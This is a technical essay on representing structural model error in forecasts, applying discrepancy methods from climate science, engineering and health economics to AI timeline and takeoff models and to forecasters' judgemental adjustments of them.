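A second modeller suspects that the damper is at fault but does not know why, and so lets the damping vary at random. The fit is now good, but Oliver and colleagues still do not allow this modeller to extrapolate, because the variation could be quite different for a heavier mass.

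A third modeller uses the same random damping, but has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less. The variation fitted to the mass of 1 should therefore be more than wide enough for a mass of 5. Measurements of the mass of 2 support this, since the standard deviation of the damping falls from 0.041 to 0.023. The forecast for the mass of 5 covers the true speed comfortably.

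The last two modellers have identical equations and data, but only one has a tested explanation of the error, which entitles that modeller to extrapolate. For coding uplift, a forecaster might suspect that growth lags because programmers have to review the AI's code. If so, companies that review less should show less of a lag, and the forecaster could check that before assuming that the lag will shrink as AI becomes more reliable.

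Oliver and colleagues admit that this does not protect against unknown phenomena. If something affects the prediction but none of the observations, the modeller cannot detect that it is missing, or even that the tests were inadequate.

### What AI forecasters can borrow

Conservation of energy will still hold in 2100, and it limits what the future climate can do whatever values the uncertain parameters take. AI forecasting has few such constraints. The supply of chips and electricity sets limits, and the definition of effective compute holds by construction. But the forecast depends mostly on laws that are themselves uncertain, such as a constant doubling time or an S-shaped automation curve. These laws correspond to the component formulas in the damper example, and AI forecasting has no counterpart to Newton's law.

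Climate scientists also have records long enough to check whether a model's errors persist for decades. The 5-month doubling time comes from surveys that cover only seven months.

Climate modellers can compare a simple model with a high-resolution simulator. The AI Futures Model is more detailed than the three-parameter model, but its extra detail is mostly further assumptions about research, and no one has tuned it to a well-measured system the way CLIMBER-2 was tuned to the Atlantic.

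Many teams have built climate models, and researchers treat the spread between the models as one source of uncertainty. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) separates this source from model inadequacy. AI forecasters have only a handful of models, and those are not independent.

The procedures carry over to AI forecasting better than the numbers do. An AI forecaster can write down how persistent the model's errors are, list the improvements that would bring the model closer to reality, and vary each guess in turn. AI forecasters also get feedback sooner. A climate scientist has to wait decades to learn whether a discrepancy for 2100 was reasonable, but AI forecasters can soon check much of what they expect to happen over the next two years.

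### Can a small structural error ruin a probability forecast?

All these methods assume that a simulator which is nearly right gives probabilities that are nearly right, or that a modest δ can repair them. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, deny this for nonlinear models. They imagine a pond of fish whose population, as a fraction r of the maximum, changes every week. An apprentice forecaster uses the rule

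next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule gives 90% weight to the apprentice's formula and 10% to a similar curve, so the apprentice's prediction for the following week is never off by more than 0.005.

Frigg and colleagues represented uncertainty about the initial population with 1,024 nearby values and ran them forward under both rules. After two and four weeks, the two distributions overlapped well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the apprentice gave high probabilities to populations that would not occur. For 2,048 other starting distributions, only about a quarter of the apprentice's week-eight forecasts were in line with the true distribution, and almost half were as far off as in the first example.

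The failure is fast because, under the apprentice's rule, the gap between nearby populations doubles each week on average. An error of 0.005 grows to 0.08 after four doublings and would exceed the whole range from 0 to 1 after eight.

Even the four-week forecasts were less reliable than they looked. The apprentice opened a casino and used them to set the payouts. Gamblers who knew no more than the apprentice bet a tenth of their money on outcomes whose forecast probabilities fell within a fixed range. Of 2,048 simulated casinos, each with a capital of £1,000,000, most went bankrupt after a few rounds and none survived much beyond 40. An owner who allowed for the error would have offered lower payouts, and for week eight would have had to use the long-run frequency of each population size instead of the forecast.

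Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to a model's equations the *hawkmoth effect*, after the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting point. They use the idea of *structural stability* to show that the pond is not a special case. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its paths only slightly, and mathematicians have proved that many systems cannot be approximated by a stable one. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first argue that it is structurally stable. They admit that nobody has rigorously proved that probability distributions must diverge when the model is not structurally stable.

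Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, contrast two readings of this argument. On the broad reading, any structural error makes the probabilities from any nonlinear model unreliable, which would undermine much of climate science. On the narrow reading, the argument casts doubt only on certain detailed forecasts, and someone has to examine each model and question separately. With other co-authors, Winsberg has since argued that neither the stability theorems nor the pond example shows any threat to forecasts such as weather forecasts.

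Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms, but their restatement is more conditional than the original. They say that structural error limits probability forecasts in principle if the model is structurally unstable, whereas the 2014 paper said that the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model.

Weather simulators are nonlinear and imperfect but still produce useful probabilities, which counts against the broad reading. The demand for an argument is stronger for AI, though, because forecasters of AC can't check their probabilities every day as weather centres can.

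That argument is easy to make for the straight line. If the true pace differs from the assumed one by 0.005 doublings a month, the error accumulates, without being amplified, to about 0.1 doublings after 21 months and moves AC by roughly two weeks. In takeoff models, faster research leads to still faster research and thresholds trigger new stages. Both can amplify a small error, and a forecaster would have to check by how much.

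### Stating a judgement that data cannot check

A forecaster who leaves out δ for AC because nobody can test it before AC arrives is in effect setting δ to zero, which nobody can check against the data either. Rougier calls this omission a calculated decision that makes life easier for climate scientists and harder for policymakers.

Thompson and Smith also favour explicit subjective judgements about how a model relates to the real system, and argue in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that these make climate models more relevant to policy. So one can take the hawkmoth effect seriously and still use an elicited discrepancy, but one cannot treat a model's own probabilities as if they applied to the world.

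Oliver and colleagues' objection is still serious, because a number from a formula can look better founded than it is. A forecaster can reduce that risk by publishing the reasons for δ and the results under several versions of it. For AC, the priors in the table give standard deviations of 2 to 5 months, a small disagreement compared with the uncertainty about the doubling time. For a milestone five years away, they give 2 to 23 months, so the choice of prior there deserves more justification than the choice of any parameter.

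Data can also refute a δ, though they cannot confirm it. If uplift is 1.5 doublings off the line within a year, all three priors were too narrow. If it stays close, all three survive, and the forecaster has learned nothing about year five. *Don't Hold Out On Me* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, considers cases where no examples of the target exist yet, and suggests that the only option may be to check whether an evaluation suits the broad properties one expects of the target. For δ, this would mean checking whether random draws from it include the plateaus and accelerations that people who study AI consider possible.

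The case for stating δ is weakest for a quantity like the chance of catastrophe. If a simulator gives a 5% chance and the forecaster adds a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 1.5 to the log-odds, the 80% interval runs from about 1% to 26%. Surveys of coding uplift would not narrow this interval unless the forecaster could explain how the simulator's errors in uplift relate to its errors in the risk. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from the 1.5, so a reader should first ask where that number came from.

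## Should the error term sit on the output or inside the equations?

The δ on the date of AC and the correction to the log-odds of a catastrophe are both *output discrepancies*. The simulator runs as if its equations were right, and the forecaster then corrects or widens the result. A modeller can also use an *internal discrepancy*, which engineers often call an embedded one, by putting the error term inside the equations or on a parameter and letting the simulator carry it through the run. Oliver and colleagues did this when they let the damping of their spring vary at random.

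An internal discrepancy acts through the simulator's equations, as parameter inflation does, but it is a separate quantity with its own distribution, like a discrepancy function. Smyl lists such embedded terms among the explicit methods, while Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues count them as a form of parameter uncertainty inflation in *Embedded Model Bias Quantification with Measurement Noise for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2025).

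The position of the error term matters in Kwa's model, where f is the fraction of R&D tasks that AI can do and so cannot exceed 1. Adding an error of ±0.23 to the output turns an f of 0.5 into a reasonable range of 0.27 to 0.73, but it turns an f of 0.95 into 0.72 to 1.18, which includes impossible values. Putting an error of ±1 inside the logistic function gives the same range for 0.5, but gives 0.87 to 0.98 for 0.95.

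### A small fault in a feedback loop

The error term's position matters most when a model feeds its output back into itself, as takeoff models do. Tom Davidson and co-authors describe the strength of the software feedback by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Their estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

If R is the cumulative research input and S the level of software, then S is proportional to R^r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then means proportionally more research, so R grows at a rate proportional to S. Together these give

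dS/dt = g · S^(2 − 1/r)

where g sets the initial pace. Let S start at 1 and initially grow fast enough to double in 5 months, so that g = ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.139 a month. For three values of r the solutions are

r = 0.9: S = (1 + gt/9)^9

r = 1: S = 2^(t/5)

r = 1.2: S = (1 − gt/6)^(−6)

| Month | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 17 | 28 | 128 |
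| 36 | 53 | 147 | 44,000 |
| 43.3 | 99 | 403 | infinite |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and S becomes infinite after about 43 months. With r at 0.9, doublings get slower, and software has improved about 99-fold by then. Real software cannot become infinitely good, so by about month 43 something the equation leaves out must be limiting growth.

Suppose a forecaster uses 0.9 and the truth is 1.2. At month 12, adding 2.4 to S would make up the difference between the two results. That difference grows to 111 by month 24 and about 44,000 by month 36. An additive error with a standard deviation of 44,000 would be far too large at month 6, when the results differ by only 0.23, and nearly half its draws would make S negative.

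Measuring the error in doublings is better, but the gap still grows from 0.6 doublings at month 12 to 2.9 at month 24 and 9.7 at month 36. The widest of the three priors for δ in the forecast of AC, the random walk in the pace, has a standard deviation of only about 2.2 doublings by month 36.

If the forecaster starts from 1.2 instead, an output error on S cannot help, because adding a finite number to an infinite S leaves it infinite. The forecaster could add an error to the date of the divergence, but that would not correct the path of software before that date, and no finite shift of the date allows for the possibility that S never diverges.

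An internal term goes where the fault is:

dS/dt = g · S^(2 − 1/r + ε)

With r at 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for ε, a shift of one standard deviation has about the same effect as moving r to 1.07 or 1.36. The 80% interval for S at month 6 runs only from 2.3 to 2.6, but the interval for the divergence date runs from 24 to 187 months, and in about 5% of draws S never diverges. Surveys in the first six months could hardly detect a model error that later moves the forecast divergence date by more than a decade.

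A constant ε has the same effect as a different r, but ε can also change during the run. Suppose that after one year the easy improvements run out and the feedback weakens to the equivalent of r = 0.9, without a sudden jump in the pace of growth. By month 43, software has improved about 700-fold. No fixed r in the original equation produces this path.

The width of ε also doesn't have to shrink as estimates of r improve, but the modeller still has to choose it, either by fitting it to data or by judgement.

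### Letting the data set the width

Sargsyan, Huan and Najm (2019), in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration*, fit the width to data. They select one or more parameters and turn each into a random variable:

Λ = λ + α · ξ

Here λ is the centre of the parameter's distribution, α sets its width, and ξ is a standard random number, such as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. This method learns λ and α together, so it fits the best distribution for the parameter instead of estimating a single best value, as ordinary calibration does.

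For any trial pair of λ and α, the simulator gives a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each observation y_i. One of the likelihoods that Sargsyan and colleagues use is

L = ∏ (1/σ_i) · exp( −(y_i − μ_i)² / 2σ_i² )

The best α makes the standard deviation of the predictions about as large as their typical misfit. If α is too small, the misfits span many standard deviations and the exponential is tiny, while if it is too large, the factor 1/σ_i lowers the likelihood.

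The model of coding uplift gives an example that can be worked by hand. Let the pace 1/d be the random parameter, and suppose that four exact surveys find these results:

| Months after August 2026 | Doublings of the gain | Average pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 1.80 | 0.15 |

The likelihood is highest when λ is the mean of the four paces, 0.20, and α is their standard deviation, 0.038. The central doubling time is 5 months, and the 80% interval for AC runs from 17 to 28 months after August 2026.

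If forecasters repeated each survey a hundred times and got the same answers, α would stay at 0.038, whereas ordinary calibration would put almost all the probability on a single pace. With ad hoc inflation, the forecaster chooses the width by judgement, and new data shrink it. Here the data determine the width, and more data make the modeller more certain of its size.

Sargsyan and colleagues split the variance of a prediction accordingly:

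variance = average of σ_f² + variance of μ_f

Here μ_f and σ_f are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction for a given λ and α. The average of σ_f² represents model error, and the variance of μ_f comes from uncertainty about λ and α. They tested this by fitting a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic to noisy data from a slightly more complicated curve, with 10 to 10,000 observations. As the number of observations grew, the part due to uncertainty about λ and α kept falling, while the part due to model error levelled off at a value that depended on how good the model was.

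In another of their tests, the simulator grows exponentially but the true process levels off, which is a common worry about AI forecasts. As observations accumulated, ordinary calibration gave ever narrower uncertainty bands that missed the true values, while the embedded version gave bands about as wide as the simulator's actual error.

They also tested the method on a chemical simulator that describes the ignition of a fuel in two reaction steps. They calibrated it to a far more detailed simulator with 255 chemical species and 2,289 reactions. The detailed simulator has no measurement noise, so every mismatch was model error. With data from 1,331 operating conditions, ordinary calibration left almost no uncertainty, whereas the embedded term gave a spread that fairly described the actual mismatches.

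The survey example also shows a weakness of the fitted distribution, which reflects how badly a straight line fits the data but not the direction in which they depart from it. Growth is slowing, and between months 9 and 12 the pace was only 0.06 doublings a month. At that pace, AC would arrive in month 53, far outside the interval of 17 to 28 months. A Gaussian process on the output would at least lower the prediction for month 13.

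This happens because the likelihood treats each survey as if it had its own doubling time. The exact likelihood would require a single straight line to pass through all four points, which is impossible, so it is zero for any λ and α. Sargsyan and colleagues faced the general form of this problem, so they use approximations that compare the observations one at a time.

They say the uncertainty the method adds does not necessarily make an inadequate model more valid, and they call extrapolation in any sense "a dangerous task". With few observations, the priors can dominate the result, and λ and α can be hard to tell apart.

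### Noise on the curve or variation in the steel

*Plasticity models of material variability based on uncertainty quantification techniques* (Rizzi, Jones and colleagues, 2018) compared both placements of the error term on real engineering data. The data came from stretching 3D-printed stainless steel specimens by machine and recording the force. There were six batches, each with 120 nominally identical specimens. Each specimen's record is a smooth curve that rises steeply and then flattens, but stiffness and strength vary between specimens.

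In the additive version, all specimens in a batch share the same parameters, and an independent random error at each point accounts for the scatter. This fit made the stiffness look precisely known and overestimated the measurement noise, at 0.027 gigapascals compared with about 0.020 from the raw data. Its simulated curves were jagged, and some showed stress in unstretched steel. In the embedded version, the parameters vary between specimens. It attributed most of the scatter to variation in stiffness and strength, estimated the noise at about its actual size, and produced smooth curves that spread out like the measured ones.

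Sargsyan and colleagues found a similar result using 42 measurements of ignition time. Without an embedded term, their calibration treated the simulator's errors as instrument noise. Adding the term brought the noise estimate closer to the experimenters' own figure of about 10%.

The steel study is weaker evidence about Kennedy and O'Hagan's method than it may seem, because its additive error was plain noise, independent from point to point, whereas a Gaussian process would have produced smooth deviations. The specimens also differ physically, so a random stiffness literally describes the batch. Rizzi and colleagues offer a way to distinguish this kind of variation from an error in the model's form, which is to check whether the model fits each specimen's curve well with parameters specific to that specimen. If it does, the variation lies between specimens, but a systematic departure in even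 one curve means the model's form is wrong.

The same check would work for coding uplift. A random d would be the right description if every AI company's uplift followed a straight line with its own doubling time. If the line bends at every company, a random d only widens the forecast's uncertainty range without modeling the bend.

A follow-up study shows that it matters a great deal which part of the model receives the error term. The first study attributed all the scatter beyond measurement noise to the material. But the specimens' dimensions also varied, by 2 to 10% depending on the batch, and rough or porous specimens carry load on less than their measured area. The follow-up, *Bayesian Modeling of Inconsistent Plastic Response due to Material Variability* (Rizzi, Khalil and colleagues, 2018), therefore added a correction factor for the cross-section. It also compared versions of the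 model on fit and simplicity, because error terms can make a model too complex for the data.

Similarly, an AI forecaster who attaches the only internal error term to research taste will attribute every surprise to research taste, including those caused by a compute shortage. Sargsyan and colleagues mention choosing the parameters to which the output is most sensitive. They note that this method uses the model and no data, and they consider a formal comparison of the alternatives more rigorous.

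### Errors that no parameter can absorb

Andrés Arcones and colleagues refine the method for noisy sensor data, so that known measurement noise explains as much of the misfit as it can and model error explains only the rest. If surveys of uplift typically miss the line by 0.5 doublings and survey error accounts for 0.4, subtracting the variances gives a model error of √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 doublings. The noise figure has to be right, though. If it is larger than the actual misfits, one of the likelihoods can favour parameter values that fit worse, because larger misfits are closer to the stated noise.

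Another likelihood sets the predicted standard deviation equal to the size of the misfit. If errors follow a bell curve, their average size is only about 0.8 standard deviations, so the predictions are too narrow. Andrés Arcones and colleagues also correct this width, multiplying it by √(π/2), or about 1.25.

An observation that no change in the parameters can explain is a harder problem. The disagreement about today's coding uplift is one example, since changing d does not affect it. Andrés Arcones and colleagues propose two new likelihoods that compare the misfits as a group with the predicted spread as a group, so the fit no longer has to match each observation separately. This makes it less sensitive to observations that fit poorly, but it does not add the missing width at t = 0. The forecaster needs to add a term on today's uplift to do that.

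Unlike a random d that stays constant within each run, an internal term that varies over time can produce a plateau. The random walk in the pace of growth is such a term, since it amounts to writing the model as dx/dt = 1/d + ε(t). But an internal term cannot add a process that the equations leave out. For example, varying research taste in the AI Futures Model cannot account for AI designing better chips.

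In return, an internal error term carries over to the simulator's other outputs, as a widened parameter does. Andrés Arcones and colleagues point out that an output correction leaves the parameter estimates overconfident, along with any other quantity computed from them. They therefore test whether an internal term fitted to temperature readings in reinforced concrete can give a reasonable uncertainty for heat flow, which the sensors do not measure. Similarly, an error term in the pace of software progress, fitted to surveys of uplift, would widen a forecast of takeoff length, but whether it did so by the right amount would depend on whether the same fault affects both uplift and takeoff length.

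### Judging the errors one link at a time

Health economists have worked on a problem even closer to AI forecasting, because they usually have no observations of the output at all. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, studied a model that helps decide whether doctors should prescribe exercise. It predicts the net benefit per person compared with doing nothing:

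net benefit = value of the added health − added cost

The model is a decision tree that follows people through taking up exercise, keeping it up or not, and ending in one of eight health states, the possible combinations of heart disease, stroke and diabetes. Data exist for individual links, such as how much exercise lowers the risk of disease, but nobody has measured the total costs and health effects of the two policies over a lifetime.

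Strong and colleagues drew the uncertain parameters 100,000 times. They valued a year in full health at £20,000 and found a mean net benefit of £247 per person, with a 95% interval from −£315 to £1,002 and a 77% chance that the programme is worth its cost. These figures cover only parameter uncertainty, not the known errors in the tree. For instance, the tree treats the three diseases as independent, and it gives someone with both heart disease and diabetes a single date of onset, though one usually comes first.

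Averaging over several models would not solve this, because the weights would have to come from data on the output. Short-term results can stand in for long-term ones, but they test only the parts of each model that produce them. AI forecasters would have the same problem if they weighted their models by fit to present coding uplift, because today's uplift hardly tests what a model assumes about research after AC.

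A Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration also needs output data, and Strong and colleagues think that judging the error of the whole model directly would be hard. They divide the model into small functions that each turn a few inputs into an intermediate result. If a function would not give the true result even with the true inputs, they add a discrepancy term to it, with a distribution based on judgement. They then use a sensitivity analysis to find which of these terms contribute most to the uncertainty of the output, and the modellers rebuild those parts.

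*When is a model good enough* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) takes the method further by calculating how much a decision-maker would gain from learning the discrepancies exactly. It treats this gain as a rough upper bound on the value of improving the model, so if knowing the discrepancies would hardly ever change the decision, a better model isn't worth building.

GATE, the closest counterpart among AI models, is already divided into modules, so we can ask whether each would give the true output if it received the true input. Given the true amount of effective compute, the automation module would probably still return the wrong share of tasks that AI can do, because its list of tasks is fixed. An economist who thinks new tasks will appear could add an error term to that share. GATE would then carry the error into economic output and investment, and from there back into compute. An error term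 added to GDP at the end would leave out this feedback.

These distributions are still judgements about quantities that may never have been measured, so Oliver and colleagues' objection to untested error terms applies to them too. Experts may find it easier to judge a single link than a date of AC, but they have to judge many links. They also have to say whether the errors are related, because errors with a common cause add up instead of largely cancelling as independent errors do. Since these judgements are rough, the distributions should be wide.

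### When the forecast is a comparison

The net benefit of an exercise programme is a difference between two futures. So is the effect of an AI policy. Suppose a simulator predicts that AC will arrive at time η_A without a policy and at η_B with it, and the forecaster adds the same output discrepancy to both dates:

(η_B + δ) − (η_A + δ) = η_B − η_A

The discrepancy cancels, so it adds nothing to the uncertainty about the policy's effect, whether its standard deviation is 8 months or 8 years.

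The forecaster could give each scenario a discrepancy of its own. If both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the difference has standard deviation

σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

If the error terms for the forecasts with and without a policy each have a standard deviation (σ) of 8 months and are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11 months. Even with a correlation of 0.99, it is about 34 days. To study a policy with a small effect, a forecaster would therefore have to judge the correlation far more precisely than anyone can.

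An internal discrepancy makes that judgement unnecessary, because the simulator applies the same error to both scenarios and calculates how much of it cancels. In the takeoff example, a milestone of a 100-fold improvement in software arrives after 43 months if r is 0.9 and after 23 months if r is 1.2. A policy that permanently slows research by 10% delays it by 4.8 months in the slower case and 2.6 months in the faster one. The delays differ by only 2.2 months, compared with 20 months for the dates, but the effect of the policy is still uncertain by a factor of almost two. If the policy is instead a complete halt of six weeks, the delay is six weeks for every r, so the error in the feedback cancels entirely.

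In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, while its smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of six weeks.

Adding a year of uncertainty shared by both scenarios to the date of dangerous capabilities would not change the estimated postponement of 2 to 3 days. An error in the modelled link between training runs and later progress would change it. If 20% of the delay carried through, the postponement would be about 8 days. The two scenarios could also differ in ways the model leaves out, for example if other companies responded to the delay by slowing down or speeding up. That error would exist only in the scenario with the delay, so the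 forecaster would have to add a term there and justify its size.

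## How do the makers of AI forecasting models allow for model error now?

There appears to be no published Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration of an AI forecasting model. Forecasters allow for structural error mostly after the simulation has finished, by moving or stretching the distribution of dates by hand. Some also run several versions of a model and average the results.

### What each model varies

| Model | What varies | What stays fixed | Allowance for structural error |
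|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Parameters, in a Monte Carlo run | The production functions, and the paths of labour and productivity | None in the Monte Carlo run |
| GATE | Parameters and a few switches, which the user sets | The three modules and the list of labour tasks | Alternative settings and a list of limitations |
| AI Futures Model | Parameters, in a Monte Carlo run | Most of the equations | Several ways to locate AC, and adjustments by judgement |

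GATE's switches replace small parts of its structure. One lets a user assume either that workers whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks, or that they all leave the labour force. Another makes investors ignore some of the benefit that their research brings to others. Running GATE with both settings of a switch shows how much that assumption matters. *GATE* presents the two labour settings as opposite extremes, chosen partly because anything in between is harder to compute, and a user who wants a single forecast has to decide how likely each is. The paper's introduction describes other limitations without estimating their effect. For example, GATE cannot represent an algorithm that helps large training runs more than small ones.

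The AI Futures Model samples its parameters with some correlations, so in runs where AI's coding skill improves quickly, its research taste tends to as well. Its makers say that data support only some parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They run the simulation into the 2050s and beyond, but acknowledge that the further ahead it runs, the more likely reality is to diverge dramatically from it. A discrepancy term whose variance grows over time would quantify that concern. The model has no such term, so each forecaster adjusts its output to reach an *all-things-considered forecast*, a final distribution that accounts for whatever they think the model misses.

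### Lifland's adjustments

When the AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025, Eli Lifland published its output with his own parameter values, along with his adjusted forecast.

| | Model's output | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AC, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| AC, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| AC to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| AC to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

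Lifland leaves the simulator's equations and parameters unchanged, so his adjustment is an output discrepancy, set by judgement instead of calibration. Its mean is positive because he expects AC later than the model predicts. It also has a long tail. Adding a year and a half to every simulated date would have moved the 90th percentile only to about 2064. Measured from the end of 2025, his median wait is about 1.3 times the model's, and his 90th-percentile wait is about 1.6 times the model's.

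A multiplicative error term can reproduce both changes:

ln T = ln η + δ

Here T is the real wait for AC and η is the simulated one. If both distributions were lognormal, with the medians and 90th percentiles in the table, δ would have a mean of about 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The real wait would then have an 80% chance of being between half and a little over three times the simulated wait. On these assumptions, model error accounts for just under a fifth of the variance of ln T, and the parameters account for the rest. Lifland did not calculate any of this, and his parameter ranges may already include some allowance for model error.

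Lifland gave a later date mainly because of the missing equation for training data and the model's unknown limitations and mistakes. To allow for the unknowns, he relied on experience with the project's previous model. That model had predicted the *superhuman coder* (SC), a milestone similar to AC but somewhat more demanding, for December 2028. Lifland had distrusted it and said 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is weak evidence for a positive mean, because it is one case and, since no SC had arrived, he was comparing his old forecast with his new beliefs. He made a smaller allowance this time because his team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

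Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast the other way, cutting the chance that getting from AC to superintelligence would take three years or more from the model's 57% to 40%. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could shorten a takeoff. It also leaves out the possibility that AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute. These processes take time to have an effect, which fits the pattern of his adjustments. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under three years by 17 percentage points, but the chance of one in under a year by only 4. He expected unknown faults to make the real takeoff slower than the simulated one, but thought the known omissions mattered more.

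Lifland applied the corrections to the model's outputs, so he had to choose each one separately, and nothing in the procedure checks that they are consistent. For instance, a shortage of training data could delay AC and also slow progress after it, but moving the AC date later doesn't by itself lengthen the simulated takeoff.

### The same model with other corrections

Daniel Kokotajlo adjusted the same model's forecasts in December 2025. With his parameters, the model gave medians of 2029 for AC and 2030 for SAR, and he moved both back by a year. He also widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050.

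Some of his reasons favoured earlier dates and others favoured later ones. His intuition said that AC was less than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. He was nervous about how much the model relied on METR's time horizons. Making the growth of time horizons purely exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, moved AC five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, the exponential version gave 2030. He wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, but some private information pointed to earlier ones. He expected his next revision to be towards shorter timelines, which means his current forecast did not yet include everything he knew.

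The revision did go that way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements and revised parameter estimates. By August, his allowance for model error had almost disappeared. The AI Futures Project reported that he accepted the model's date for AC, moved it one month earlier and made the distribution slightly narrower. He dropped the extra year without discussing the caution that had been one of the reasons for it. The model had improved in the meantime, which may justify the change, but readers cannot tell how much of the year each improvement removed.

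Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in August, felt the model was "too confident" in giving a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted the simulated runs so that his takeoff forecast would reflect the change. If he had based the weights on only those two dates, each run with AC before 2030 would count as 0.86 of a run (60/70), runs with AC between 2030 and 2035 would keep their weight, and later runs would count double. In the December version of the model, runs with a later AC tended to have a slower takeoff, so such weights would also make the takeoff forecast slower.

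Reweighting resembles parameter inflation because counting the late runs double gives more probability to the parameter values that made them late. Reweighting can't add a future that no run contains, such as the long plateau in coding uplift that a straight-line trend never produces.

Halstead's other correction is closer to an explicit discrepancy term. He was estimating the length of the takeoff from AC to *TED-AI*, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each run, he drew a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or infinity, with equal chances, to allow for the model's omission of automated hardware research. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that an idealised model leaves out.

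| Simulated takeoff | Takeoff after Halstead's correction |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months (75%) or 6 months (25%) |
| 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 years | 4 years (75%) or 2 years (25%) |
| 20 years | 20, 10, 5 or 2 years (25% each) |

The correction cuts the probability of a takeoff longer than five years by half, and of one longer than ten years by three quarters. The numbers are guesses, like Lifland's, but Halstead stated the rule, so a reader who thinks hardware automation will be slow can change the maximum lengths and rerun the calculation.

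The final forecasts for AC that Lifland and colleagues published in August differ far more in their tails than in their early dates.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

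The three worked on the same model. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, while their 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart. Some of the gap comes from their parameter values and some from their corrections, but the percentiles alone don't show how much comes from each.

The intended scope of the corrections was also unclear for a time. The AI Futures Project had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, such as a government slowing AI down. In August it admitted that the forecasters had hardly thought about this and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now forecast on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The problem would have come up earlier if they had defined δ in writing, because the modeller has to say which reality the simulator is being compared with.

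A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when AC will arrive. The reply was that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily rise, especially if AC began to look further away. This is a reasonable expectation for the total uncertainty, but the part due to model error need not shrink at all. When the forecasters moved their dates sharply forward in November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the modelling might contain errors but that these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. That is also a judgement about structural error, and they did not quantify it.

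### Three anchors in one model

Forecasters can also use several model structures, so that the forecast does not depend on a single doubtful assumption. The AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue to its model in August 2026 because it had come to see time horizons alone as a weak basis for forecasting AC. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does.

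Each of the three *anchors* helps set the level of effective compute at which the model reaches AC. The module that combines human and AI coding labour has three unknowns: today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the capability at which AI can do them all. With the time-horizon or revenue anchor, the modellers estimate that capability by extrapolating a trend to a chosen threshold. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, and a rise of that size takes about a year at the current pace. The modellers expect growth to slow soon, so their median estimates of the current rate are only five- to sevenfold a year. With the uplift anchor, they enter the current doubling time of the gain from AI, and the model calculates the capability needed for AC.

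Each forecaster gave the three anchors weights, with the most for uplift, and the model combined the results into a mixture:

p(T) = w₁ · p₁(T) + w₂ · p₂(T) + w₃ · p₃(T)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the distributions of AC dates under the three anchors, and the weights w add up to 1. In a Monte Carlo run, this means choosing an anchor at random according to the weights and then drawing a date from its distribution. Statisticians call the general method *model averaging*. In the Bayesian version, the weights depend on how well each model predicted the data, but nobody has observed an AC, so the forecasters chose their weights by judgement.

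The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means, so averaging models widens a forecast only as far as their means differ. Suppose the three anchors have equal weights and give mean waits of 20, 22 and 24 months, each with a standard deviation of 12 months. These means are so close that the mixture's standard deviation is only 12.1 months.

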